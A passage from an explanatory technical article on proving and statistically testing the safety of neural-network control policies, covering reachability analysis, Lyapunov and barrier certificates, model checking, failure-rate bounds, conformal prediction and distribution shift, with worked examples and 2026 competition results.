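| Full precision, with a floating-point format given as part of the question | NP-complete | At least as hard as any problem in PSPACE |

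Quantisation alone does not put verification in a harder complexity class. The increase to PSPACE requires both a bit-vector specification and a number format that is not fixed in advance. It takes only seven digits to specify a format of a million bits, but a single input in that format may then be a million bits long, so a counterexample can be too long to check quickly. This mismatch cannot arise if the network is already quantised, because it contains numbers in its own format. With linear specifications, if any counterexample exists, a short one does too. Alsmann and colleagues say that a 2021 PSPACE-hardness result has caused confusion on this point because it used bit-vector specifications.

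Verifying an 8-bit integer policy against a requirement such as a minimum braking command is therefore in the same complexity class as verification in exact arithmetic. Worst-case complexity does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify, and the practical evidence is less encouraging. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly −1 or +1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's 45 specifications, and no tool proved any of the other nine. These image networks have around a million parameters, however, and a small control policy should be easier to verify.

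### Choosing inputs that include the shift

A proof covers shifted inputs only if they lie in X. In the hand-worked network, suppose a drifting sensor reports x₂ as 0.48, above the assumed limit of 0.4. With x₁ at 0.5, the braking command drops to 0.02, which breaks the requirement. The proof is still correct, because this input lies outside X.

Verification can also measure how much shift a network tolerates. If an engineer raises the upper limit on x₂ in small steps, the specification holds until the limit passes 0.45, so the brake tolerates a drift of 0.05 in that sensor. If both sensors drift in the harmful direction at once, it tolerates only 0.025 in each. These figures are more useful than a statement that the network is safe, because the engineer can compare them with the sensors' known drift.

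X is harder to choose for camera images, because letting every pixel vary a little does not represent rain or a tilted camera. The LinearizeNN benchmark places an image generator in front of the taxiing controller. The generator draws the runway scene from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. X then has four dimensions instead of thousands, but the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw. Another benchmark uses the same approach for slanted handwritten digits, and six tools decided all 72 of its questions.

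The shifts that verifiers can handle may be much smaller than real ones. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, a typical specification covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An ordinary knock to the mount would move the camera much further. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 specifications and refuted six.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that X can't usually be set to "all realistic inputs" because there is no mathematical definition of them. Engineers commonly use small regions around the training examples instead. These regions are convenient for checking the effects of noise, but they leave out the unfamiliar inputs that matter most after a shift.

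### Safe decisions on an unsafe journey

Even a proof over the right inputs concerns one decision at a time. Suppose that a robot moves at 2 metres per second, and that an engineer has proved that its policy always brakes by at least 1 metre per second squared when an obstacle is within 1 metre. Stopping from that speed takes

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

The robot can obey the specification at every step and still hit the obstacle, so ruling out a collision requires a proof about the whole journey. Requiring the policy to brake at 2 metres per second squared would stop the robot after exactly 1 metre, but only if the brakes deliver the deceleration it commands.

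## Proving safety of the policy and the physical system together

Proving safety over a whole trajectory requires both the policy and a model of the machine, which is an equation that gives the next state for each state and action. The proof holds only while the real machine follows this equation or deviates from it by no more than the margin the engineer included.

### Following a set of states through time

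Reachability analysis starts with all the states in which the machine might begin and calculates where it could be after each control period. The verifier uses the bound propagation described earlier to bound the actions that the policy could choose anywhere in the current set. It then applies the equation for one control period to those states and actions, checks that the resulting set contains no unsafe state, and repeats the process from that set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a version that holds the action constant during each period but follows the motion continuously, so it also catches collisions that would occur between two decisions.

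Take a machine with a single state x, which drifts away from its target at 0 unless the policy acts:

x′ = 1.1x + 0.2u

Here x′ is the next state and u is the action. With the policy u = −x, the next state is 0.9x. If the machine starts between −1 and 1, the range of possible states shrinks by a tenth at each step.

A calculation that treats x and u as independent does not show this. The actions also lie between −1 and 1, so the verifier has to allow for x = 1 and u = 1 together, although the policy never chooses u = 1 when x = 1. The range then seems to grow by 30 per cent a step. The table shows how far from the target the machine could be in each case, and in two further cases where the coefficient 1.1 changes.

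| Step | Exact | x and u treated as independent | Coefficient 1.25 | Any coefficient from 1.05 to 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.69 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.86 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3.71 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

If any state beyond 2 is unsafe, the crude calculation is inconclusive, although the machine is safe.

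Verifiers avoid most of this growth by bounding the action as a function of the state. Suppose a neural policy's action always lies within 0.1 of −x. The next state then lies within 0.02 of 0.9x, and the range after five steps is ±0.67. Splitting the starting range into ten equal pieces also helps, giving ±0.90 even with the crude calculation. But for a machine with twelve state variables, splitting each variable's range into ten would produce a trillion pieces.

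If the coefficient shifts to 1.25, the next state becomes 1.05x, so the machine moves further from its target at each step and the proof no longer applies. With the coefficient at 1.1, the machine also stops returning to its target if the motor delivers half the commanded action or less.

An engineer can allow for such changes in advance. If the proof covers every coefficient from 1.05 to 1.15, the next state lies between 0.85x and 0.95x, so the range still shrinks. The coefficient may vary within those limits from one step to the next, but a shift to 1.25 still invalidates the proof.

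### Shapes that turn and clocks that tick faster

The shape a verifier uses to store a set also matters. Suppose each step rotates the set of states by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees is 41 per cent wider than the original. A verifier that stores only upright boxes repeats this enlargement at every step, so after eight steps the true set has returned to its starting position, but the box is sixteen times too wide. Some tools therefore use shapes that can rotate with the set, such as the zonotopes from set-based training.

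Fast control also makes safety harder to prove. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that a higher control frequency usually improves performance but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because approximation errors enter at every step. A small drone policy that makes 500 decisions a second takes 2,500 steps in five seconds of flight, while most closed-loop benchmarks have 50 steps or fewer.

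### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for programs that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural controllers, all on the same 64-core server. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, so they are similar in size to many policies for small devices. The report describes only two of the controllers, those for spacecraft docking and navigation, as trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others imitate conventional controllers.

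The table shows some of the results. Each number is the time in seconds a tool took to complete a proof, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Width of the starting set | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 20 m for the car in front, 1 m for the car behind, 0.2 m/s for both speeds | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
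| Unicycle | 0.05 in both positions, 0.01 in heading and speed | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 0.2 in both positions | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 0.2 in both positions | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 in three positions and three velocities | 50 | 33.4 | 3,466 | Not proved | – |
| Cart-pole | 0.2 in position and angle, 0.1 in their rates of change | 500 | Smaller set only, 227 | Not proved | – | – |
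| Spacecraft docking | 36 m in both positions, 0.56 m/s in both velocities | 40 | Not proved | – | Not proved | – |

Together, the tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, one of them only in a simplified form. They settled some by finding a violation, such as an aircraft controller that let the aircraft leave its permitted range. Docking and the full cart-pole problem remain open.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only on a set a hundred times narrower in each direction. Even CORA's proof assumes that the drone weighs exactly 1.4 kilograms and starts level without rotating, so it doesn't cover a drone that starts with a one-degree tilt.

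CORA's cart-pole proof covers 40 per cent of the starting range in each of four variables, or less than 3 per cent of the starting set by volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the rapid control steps make this benchmark hard. They say docking is hard because of its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with distance from the target. A thin margin probably contributes, because at the nearest starting corner and the highest starting speed, the spacecraft is only 0.007 metres per second below the limit, so almost any overestimate in the computed set crosses it. JuliaReach proved the docking rule with the range of starting velocities halved.

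The timing of a controller's decisions can change whether it meets its specification. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. But immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the required range from one corner of the starting set. An engineer who speeds up a verified policy therefore needs a new proof, even though faster control normally helps. If the policy runs at irregular intervals on a shared processor, the proof must cover every interval that can occur.

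Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested their newer tool, CLIPPER, on twelve specifications from the previous year's competition. They replaced the continuous motion with a simpler calculation that jumps from one control step to the next. Four of the specifications fail under this simplification, including three that tools in the 2026 competition proved for continuous motion. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, all but the quadrotor and docking specifications, while CORA proved five. CLIPPER traces bounds back through several steps at once, which preserves connections between earlier and later states, and it can split the set of possible states partway through a run as well as at the start.

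*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward analysis with a backward one and reports that this outperforms existing reachability methods.

### How narrow the proved conditions are

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second behind another at 32 to 32.2. The gap between them is 79 to 100 metres, and the required distance is about 52. The front car then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The tools proved that the gap stays large enough for five seconds, at which point the front car is still travelling at about 23 metres per second. The proof does not cover an emergency stop, a different cruising speed or anything after five seconds. The equations also use fixed values for air drag and for how quickly each car responds to a command, so worn brakes could invalidate the result even within those five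 seconds.

The unicycle benchmark is a simple model of a car that must reach a small target area within ten seconds. If its distances are in metres, the starting positions fill a square 5 centimetres across, the starting headings differ by about half a degree, and the starting speeds differ by one centimetre per second. The model allows a disturbance in acceleration of only 0.0001 metres per second squared. JuliaReach still had to split this set of starting states into 21 pieces. Covering one square metre of starting positions, every heading, and speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second would take about 25 million sets of the original size. At seven seconds per set, the competition server would need more than five years. Larger sets might work in some places, and many servers could share the task, but the controller may fail from some of these states.

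VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, gives the pilot one of nine instructions every second, such as "do not descend". In the benchmark, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools were tested with a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest, so none of them covered every sequence of choices.

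| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

The original requirement must hold for every permitted choice, so a single sequence of choices that violates it is enough to disprove it. The requirement therefore fails at 22.5 feet per second. At 19.5 feet per second, it has not been proved for a pilot who varies the acceleration.

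No network could have prevented the failures at the two highest speeds. Suppose the other aircraft starts 129 feet below and the pilot's aircraft is descending at 25.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at the benchmark's limit of a third of the acceleration of gravity, the separation after two seconds is 99.5 feet, which is too small to meet the requirement. Before retraining a network because of a violation, an engineer should therefore check whether any policy could have avoided it.

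### Turning the states into cells

These proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. To prove safety for unlimited time, a verifier can divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and work out which cells the machine could enter next from each one. If no chain of these moves leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, the machine stays safe indefinitely.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied this method to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. Their model has two state variables, distance from the centre line and heading. As in the LinearizeNN benchmark, an image generator replaces the camera, so the proof's coverage is limited in the same way.

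Fast control is hard to verify partly because the analysis divides the state space into cells. Suppose an aircraft drifts towards the centre line at 20 centimetres per second and each cell is 10 centimetres wide. With one decision a second, the aircraft moves two cells inwards per step. With a hundred decisions a second, it moves 2 millimetres per step. If the calculation has an error of 3 millimetres, it cannot rule out a move from the edge of a cell into the next cell outwards. Over many steps, such moves can form a path off the taxiway that no real aircraft would follow.

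For this reason, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues model control as continuous. Within each cell, they replace the network with a linear approximation plus an error band, then follow the aircraft's motion over a longer interval. Each approximation has to hold for every state the aircraft could reach during that interval, including states outside the original cell.

### Lyapunov functions

A certificate can cover unlimited time without following the machine step by step. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If that number keeps falling, the machine approaches the target, much as a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the condition for each control step as

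V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

where g(x) is the next state under the policy and κ is a positive number that sets how fast V must fall. In continuous time, the rate of change of V must be at most −κ · V(x).

For the machine with x′ = 0.9x, V(x) = x² works as a certificate. The next value of V is 0.81x², so V falls by 19 per cent at each step. For all coefficients from 1.05 to 1.15, V falls by at least 9.75 per cent. With a coefficient of 1.25, V rises by about 10 per cent and the certificate fails.

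The condition rarely holds for every state of a real machine, so engineers prove it for a limited region, made up of the states in a chosen box where V is below a chosen level ρ. The verifier checks that, from every state in this region, V falls and the next state is still inside the box. If both checks pass, a machine that starts in the region never leaves it and ends at the target. The proved region is usually only part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the machine eventually reaches its target.

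Li and colleagues also give a version for disturbances of limited size, such as gusts. V still falls as before at each step, but the disturbance can add up to v to it. The machine stays in the region if v / κ is at most ρ. In the example, let V be the distance from the target and ρ be 1. Without gusts, the distance shrinks by a tenth at each step, so κ is 0.1. If gusts push the machine by up to 0.05 per step, v / κ is 0.5, and a machine that starts within 1 of the target stays within 1. The same holds for gusts of up to 0.1, but stronger ones could push it out.

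### Barrier functions

Some machines have no single target state and only need to stay out of danger. For these, engineers can use the barrier function h introduced with safe training. If the policy keeps the rate of change of h at or above −α · h in every safe state, then for a machine that starts with h = h₀, h is at least h₀ · exp(−αt) after time t. So h never becomes negative, and the machine stays safe.

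A suitable h has to take account of how the machine moves. For a robot with brakes, the distance d to an obstacle is not enough, because a fast robot may be unable to stop in time. If the brakes provide 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at speed v is v² / 4, so a better choice is

h = d − v² / 4

While the robot brakes fully, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate and h stays constant, which satisfies the condition. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from the obstacle, as in the earlier braking example, h is exactly zero. If worn brakes provide only 1.5 metres per second squared of deceleration, the robot needs 1.33 metres to stop, and h immediately becomes negative, falling initially at 0.5 metres per second.

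Both kinds of certificate require an equation that is correct throughout the region the proof covers, or explicit limits on the equation's error. Because the certificates cover unlimited time, they also assume that the error will stay within those limits as the machine ages.

### Checking a certificate that a computer learned

Finding V or h by hand is difficult for a complicated machine, so researchers often train a second network to provide it. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that a separate check therefore has to cover the rest of the region.

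To check a certificate, a verifier combines it with the policy and the equation of motion into one large function. A Lyapunov proof has to show that V(g(x)) − (1 − κ) · V(x) is never positive in the region. The verifier bounds this expression over boxes of states and splits the boxes, just as it does for a policy alone. If it finds a state that breaks the condition, researchers can add that state to the training data and try again. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the smoothness of its networks to compute tighter bounds, which take a little more computation per box but leave far fewer boxes to check.

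States close to the target are hard to verify because V barely changes there. In the example, V falls by only 0.00000019 when x is 0.001, so a bound with a larger error cannot confirm the fall. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small area around the target and prove only that the machine reaches this area and stays in it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also covers this area for a levitated iron ball. It uses the solver dReal to check the Lyapunov conditions over a wider region, and a separate calculation with a linear approximation to establish stability near the target.

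The equation describing the physical system may itself be an approximation. Kaulen and colleagues report that in LSNC-ReLU, the quadrotor stability benchmark from the neural-network verification competition, a small trained network replaces the drone's original equations. This makes the problem easier for the tools, but the proofs then apply to the network rather than to those equations. To extend the proofs to the original equations, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the two, for instance by treating it as a disturbance. A real drone would differ further, because the original equations describe one that moves only in a vertical plane.

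### Temporal logic and finite models

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "return to the charger before the battery is empty". Temporal logic expresses them precisely with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For a system with a finite number of states, a program called a model checker can determine whether a policy meets such a requirement. If the system's behavior is partly random, the program can calculate the probability that the requirement is met.

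The calculation uses the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. Fixing the policy leaves only one possible action in each state, so the process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds this chain. It runs the policy in the initial state, adds the states that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the requirement holds.

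Suppose that a robot must cross a walkway of ten cells. At each step, the policy's chosen action moves it forward with probability 0.90, leaves it in place with probability 0.09 and makes it slip off with probability 0.01. The probability p that it slips off before leaving a given cell satisfies

p = 0.01 + 0.09p

which gives p ≈ 0.011. Over ten cells, the robot falls in about 10.5 per cent of crossings. It therefore fails a requirement to cross safely at least 95 per cent of the time. Storm can also find the best probability that any policy could achieve, which shows whether the policy or the task itself is the problem.

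The number of states limits this method. Dividing each of a drone's twelve state variables into ten intervals produces a trillion states and introduces errors that the proof must also cover. The requirement can add more states. If a robot must visit its charger after every third delivery, the model must also count deliveries since the last visit. Marzari and colleagues warn that combining the system with a temporal requirement can make the model exponentially larger.

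Model checking also needs a probability, or at least a range of probabilities, for every possible transition. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show how to use Storm with ranges in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. If the probability of slipping is between 0.01 and 0.03 and that of staying in place remains 0.09, the robot falls in at most 28.5 per cent of crossings. If ice raises the probability of slipping to 0.05, that limit no longer applies, and the robot falls in about 43 per cent of crossings.

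## Estimating the failure rate from simulated and real trials

Exact model checking needs a probability for every transition. An engineer who has only a simulator, or only the machine, can instead use statistical model checking, which means running the policy many times and counting the failures. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence. The method works however complicated the network is, and whether or not it has a memory, because it uses only the outcome of each trial. If the trials use the quantised network and realistic delays, the limit accounts for their effects too.

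### How many clean trials are enough

Each trial begins with a scenario drawn at random, for example a starting position and a sequence of gusts. The policy then runs for a fixed time and either meets the specification or fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ε, an engineer needs enough clean trials to bring (1 − ε)ᴺ down to δ:

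N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With δ and ε both at 1 per cent, this gives 459 trials. A policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 459 trials without a failure.

At five minutes each, 459 real flights would take 38 hours, which is feasible for a small drone. Lower failure rates soon become impractical to test. At 95 per cent confidence, n trials without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about 3/n, so *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion runs. At ten seconds per flight, that many runs would take about 950 years.

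The trials also have to be independent. A flight with a thousand decisions counts as one trial, because an error in one decision carries over to the next. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) resets the simulator before every episode and draws a new starting state and new noise. Real flights are harder to make independent. If all 459 use the same drone, they share its motors and gyroscope, and the limit applies to that drone rather than to others of the same design.

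When some trials fail, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is δ. One failure in 459 trials raises the bound from 1 to 1.44 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, an engineer needs 662 trials to allow for one failure and 838 to allow for two.

The engineer must choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose someone plans 459 trials, sees one failure and carries on to 662. A policy that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time can then pass with no failures in 459 trials or one in 662, so its chance of passing rises from 1 to 1.6 per cent. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because their limits stay valid however often the engineer looks at the results. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports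 that using these sequences took on average 50 times fewer samples than the best earlier method for such processes.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is low. Estimating an unknown rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence takes 26,492 trials, according to a formula in *RECREG* (2026).

GS and colleagues, some of whom work at Ericsson, consider a network operator that buys a policy from a vendor as a sealed program. They count a trial as a failure if the policy breaks the safety limits or misses its goal. If only safety counted, a policy could pass by ending every episode immediately, much as the ORION car avoided all collisions by never leaving the start. They repeat the trials at several strengths of sensor and actuator noise and accept the policy only at those where the upper limit on its failure rate is low enough. Each combination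 of strengths needs its own trials, so a ten-by-ten grid with 459 trials per combination would need 45,900 trials.

### Searching for rare failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose strong gusts occur in one flight in a thousand and make the drone crash in a tenth of those flights. The crash rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 459 random flights would probably include no strong gust.

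In falsification, a search program looks for failures directly. It might vary the timing and direction of a gust, keep the changes that bring the drone closer to an obstacle, and stop when it finds a collision. The collision shows that the policy can fail and gives engineers a scenario to train on. But an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate, because the program did not draw its scenarios at random.

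Importance sampling still draws scenarios at random, but draws dangerous ones more often. Suppose that an engineer assumes strong gusts occur in 1 flight in 1,000, puts them in half of 1,000 simulated flights, and sees 50 crashes, all in gusts. The tests included gusts at 500 times the assumed frequency, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimated failure rate is (50/500) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the assumed frequency is right. If gusts really occur in 1 flight in 100, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

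Proofs can also reduce the number of trials needed. If a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a fraction w of scenarios, the engineer needs to sample only from that fraction. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that this multiplies the number of runs needed by w. If w is one in a thousand, the engineer needs three million runs instead of three billion.

### Conformal prediction

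Counting failures ignores how close the other trials came to failing. Conformal prediction uses a number from each trial, called a nonconformity score, which is often the error of some prediction. Suppose that a program predicts a robot's stopping distance, and that an engineer records by how much the robot overshoots the prediction in n calibration trials. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

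k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The next error is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 trials and α at 10 per cent, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new trial comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the first 90 with 90 per cent probability. If q is 12 centimetres, allowing for an error of 12 centimetres in each prediction is enough nine times out of ten. The method still works with a poor predictor, but q is larger.

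This reasoning holds only if the calibration trials and the new trial are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely. The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. The true figure varies between sets of 99 trials according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions, and is typically within about three percentage points of 90.

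*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applied the method to a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road. An ordinary controller drives until a learned safety estimate, minus the conformal threshold, falls to zero, and then a learned safe policy takes over. The ordinary controller alone hit another car or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 trials. With α at 6 per cent, five separately trained versions of the system did so in 2 to 22 per cent, and a combination of all five did so in 4 per cent.

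A smaller α makes the safe policy take over earlier, which should reduce accidents, but the accident rate did not fall steadily as α decreased. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials and to a distribution shift that the threshold caused. The safe policy had trained mostly in states close to danger, so when it took over earlier, it had to drive in states that were rare in its training.

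They therefore propose testing the finished system again, with the threshold in place. If k of N fresh runs fail, their estimate of the probability of safety has the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1)

For the combined system, with two failures in 50, the mean safety level is 94 per cent, but at 99 per cent confidence the failure rate could be as high as 15.8 per cent. With no failures in 459 runs, the distribution assigns a probability of 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1 per cent, to safety levels below 99 per cent, which is the same result as before. The proof is flawed because α is chosen after the failures are counted, while the theorem it relies on requires α to be fixed beforehand. The resulting limits on the failure rate are still sound, since they match the Clopper–Pearson bound exactly.

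### What a shift does to the limit

All these limits assume that the conditions in use have the same distribution as those in the tests. Let P be the distribution of whole trajectories in the tests and Q their distribution in use. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. A failure is such an event, so

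failure rate in use ≤ ε + TV(P, Q)

Tiny differences at each step can add up to a large distance. If the distribution of the next state differs by at most η at every step, the distance after H steps is at most

1 − (1 − η)ᴴ

With η at 0.001 and 500 steps, this term is 0.39, which raises a tested limit of 1 per cent to 40 per cent. A drone that makes 500 decisions a second takes those steps in one second. η would have to stay below about 0.00002 to add no more than one percentage point over 500 steps.

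The worst case is possible. Suppose an ageing motor never cut out in the tests but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting out at each step. It will then cut out in 39 per cent of 500-step flights, and all of those flights will end in a crash if the drone cannot fly on three motors.

But the distance can also be large when the shift does no harm. A constant gyroscope bias as large as the standard deviation of its noise gives a distance of 0.38 for a single reading and 0.99 for 25 independent ones. The policy may cope with the bias easily, yet with 25 readings the formula allows a failure rate of about 100%. The Wasserstein distance is often more informative because it measures how far the outcomes move, so a small bias gives a small distance. SPiDR (As et al.) uses it in a proof where the disagreement between randomised simulators helps to bound the distance between simulated and real motion.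 To turn such a distance into a failure rate, an engineer also has to know how much a small change in the state affects the outcome.

### Corrections, and what each must know

If the tests included the new conditions but in the wrong proportions, the engineer can reweight the results, provided they know how common each condition is in use. The reweighted estimate may rest on very few trials. Suppose 23 of 459 clean trials had strong wind, and the drone then moves to a site where half of all flights have strong wind. Those 23 trials alone show only that the failure rate in strong wind is below 18 per cent. If no trial had strong wind, reweighting cannot help.

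Other methods allow for a shift of a stated size. The simplest follows from the formula above, but it requires an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is hard to know. If the distance is at most 0.005, an engineer can test for a failure rate of at most 0.5 per cent, which takes 919 trials without a failure, and then claim a rate of at most 1 per cent in use.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, deal with a shift that a new policy causes by itself. Their example is a car whose driving affects where a pedestrian walks. Conformal prediction gives a radius q around the pedestrian's predicted path, but q comes from data collected under the old policy. For the new policy they use

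new radius = q + β · (largest change in the car's commands)

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for a given change in the commands. If q is 0.6 metres, β is 0.5 metres per metre per second and the commands change by up to 0.2 metres per second, the new radius is 0.7 metres. Calculating β requires limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrian react to each other.

In simulation, the corrected radius contained the pedestrian's path at least 90 per cent of the time, which was the target. Without the correction, the share fell almost to zero in the early rounds. The correction mattered less in a test with six drones, where no method had any collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid each other. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction need no such limits, but they have to recalibrate continually with data from use. Their guarantee also holds only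 on average over time, so an early error could still destroy the drone.

Engineers can also measure the gap between a simulator and the real robot. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) start a robot in random states, give it random commands and compare its movement with the simulator's prediction. At least a fraction 1 − ε of future differences will be no larger than the largest found in N comparisons, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, so 459 comparisons again give 99 per cent coverage with 99 per cent confidence. At a tenth of a second each, these comparisons require less than a minute of movement. They then tested their controllers in the simulator with random disturbances of up to this size. The controllers worked on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one without further tuning.

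The measurement has two weaknesses. First, it covers only single steps. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the measured gap, 63 per cent of 100-step journeys will include at least one that does. Second, the simulator draws a new disturbance at every step, whereas a worn motor always errs in the same direction. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) lets the gap vary with the state and the command, so a robot that matches its model well at low speed can use a smaller gap there than at high speed.

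### Training, testing and enlarging the region

Many policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fail a statistical test of this kind. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) tested 25 published policies for simulated walking robots against the safety limits built into their rewards, with δ and ε at 1 per cent. Only six passed, two of which were trained by a random search method rather than deep reinforcement learning.

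Their alternative, which Cao and colleagues used for their microcontroller networks, builds the test into training and searches for policies with an evolution strategy. The program adds a random change ζ to the network's parameters θ, subtracts the same change to make a second candidate, and simulates both. It repeats this for many random changes and moves the parameters towards the candidates with the better scores:

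θ ← θ + (step size) · average of (h₊ − h₋) · ζ

Here the scores h₊ and h₋ are the two candidates' total rewards minus penalties for breaking safety limits. If raising a parameter from 2.0 to 2.1 gives a score of 52 and lowering it to 1.9 gives 48, the update increases the parameter. Because each score covers a whole flight, the method also works at high control rates, where nearly identical successive states make reinforcement learning difficult.

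The companion paper, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), describes the full cycle. The program starts with a small ellipsoid of initial states that a Lyapunov function certifies for a simplified linear model. It trains a policy on representative scenarios from this region, then tests the policy on new random ones.

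When a scenario makes the policy fail, the program adds it to the training set and resumes training. Once a policy passes, the program lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and repeats the process. If no policy passes on the larger region, the program restores the last policy that passed and stops lengthening that axis. The cycle ends when no axis can grow further.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified ones for the pole on a cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures compare volumes, which the method aims to maximise, they differ mostly because the pole on a cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. In both cases, the axes would be about 57 per cent longer on average.

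Each additional test is another chance for a bad policy to pass, so ten attempts at 99 per cent confidence could carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent of accepting one. In practice, the tests seem strict enough to keep this risk small. In the SMC-ES experiments, a policy had to complete well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a failure. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass 1,000 in a row with a probability of only 0.00004, so the total risk would stay below 1 per cent even after 200 attempts.

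Cao and colleagues compared four methods, each with five network sizes, from 2 to 32 neurons in each of two hidden layers. Two methods used an evolution strategy and two used SAC with penalties for unsafe behaviour. In each pair, one method trained a residual policy, in which the network only adds a correction to the output of a fixed linear controller. The table shows how many of each method's five network sizes passed the test.

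| Method | Cart-pole, 50 decisions a second | Cart-pole, 100 a second | Quadrotor, 50 a second | Quadrotor, 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, residual | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Evolution strategy, residual | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reinforcement learning policies failed even though their test was easier. They only had to stay within the safety limits in the initial region, while the evolved policies also had to guarantee a minimum return. But the evolved policies had far more computing time. Finding one for the quadrotor could take more than ten hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while reinforcement learning took about three hours on a single core, so the comparison does not show which method would do better with equal resources.

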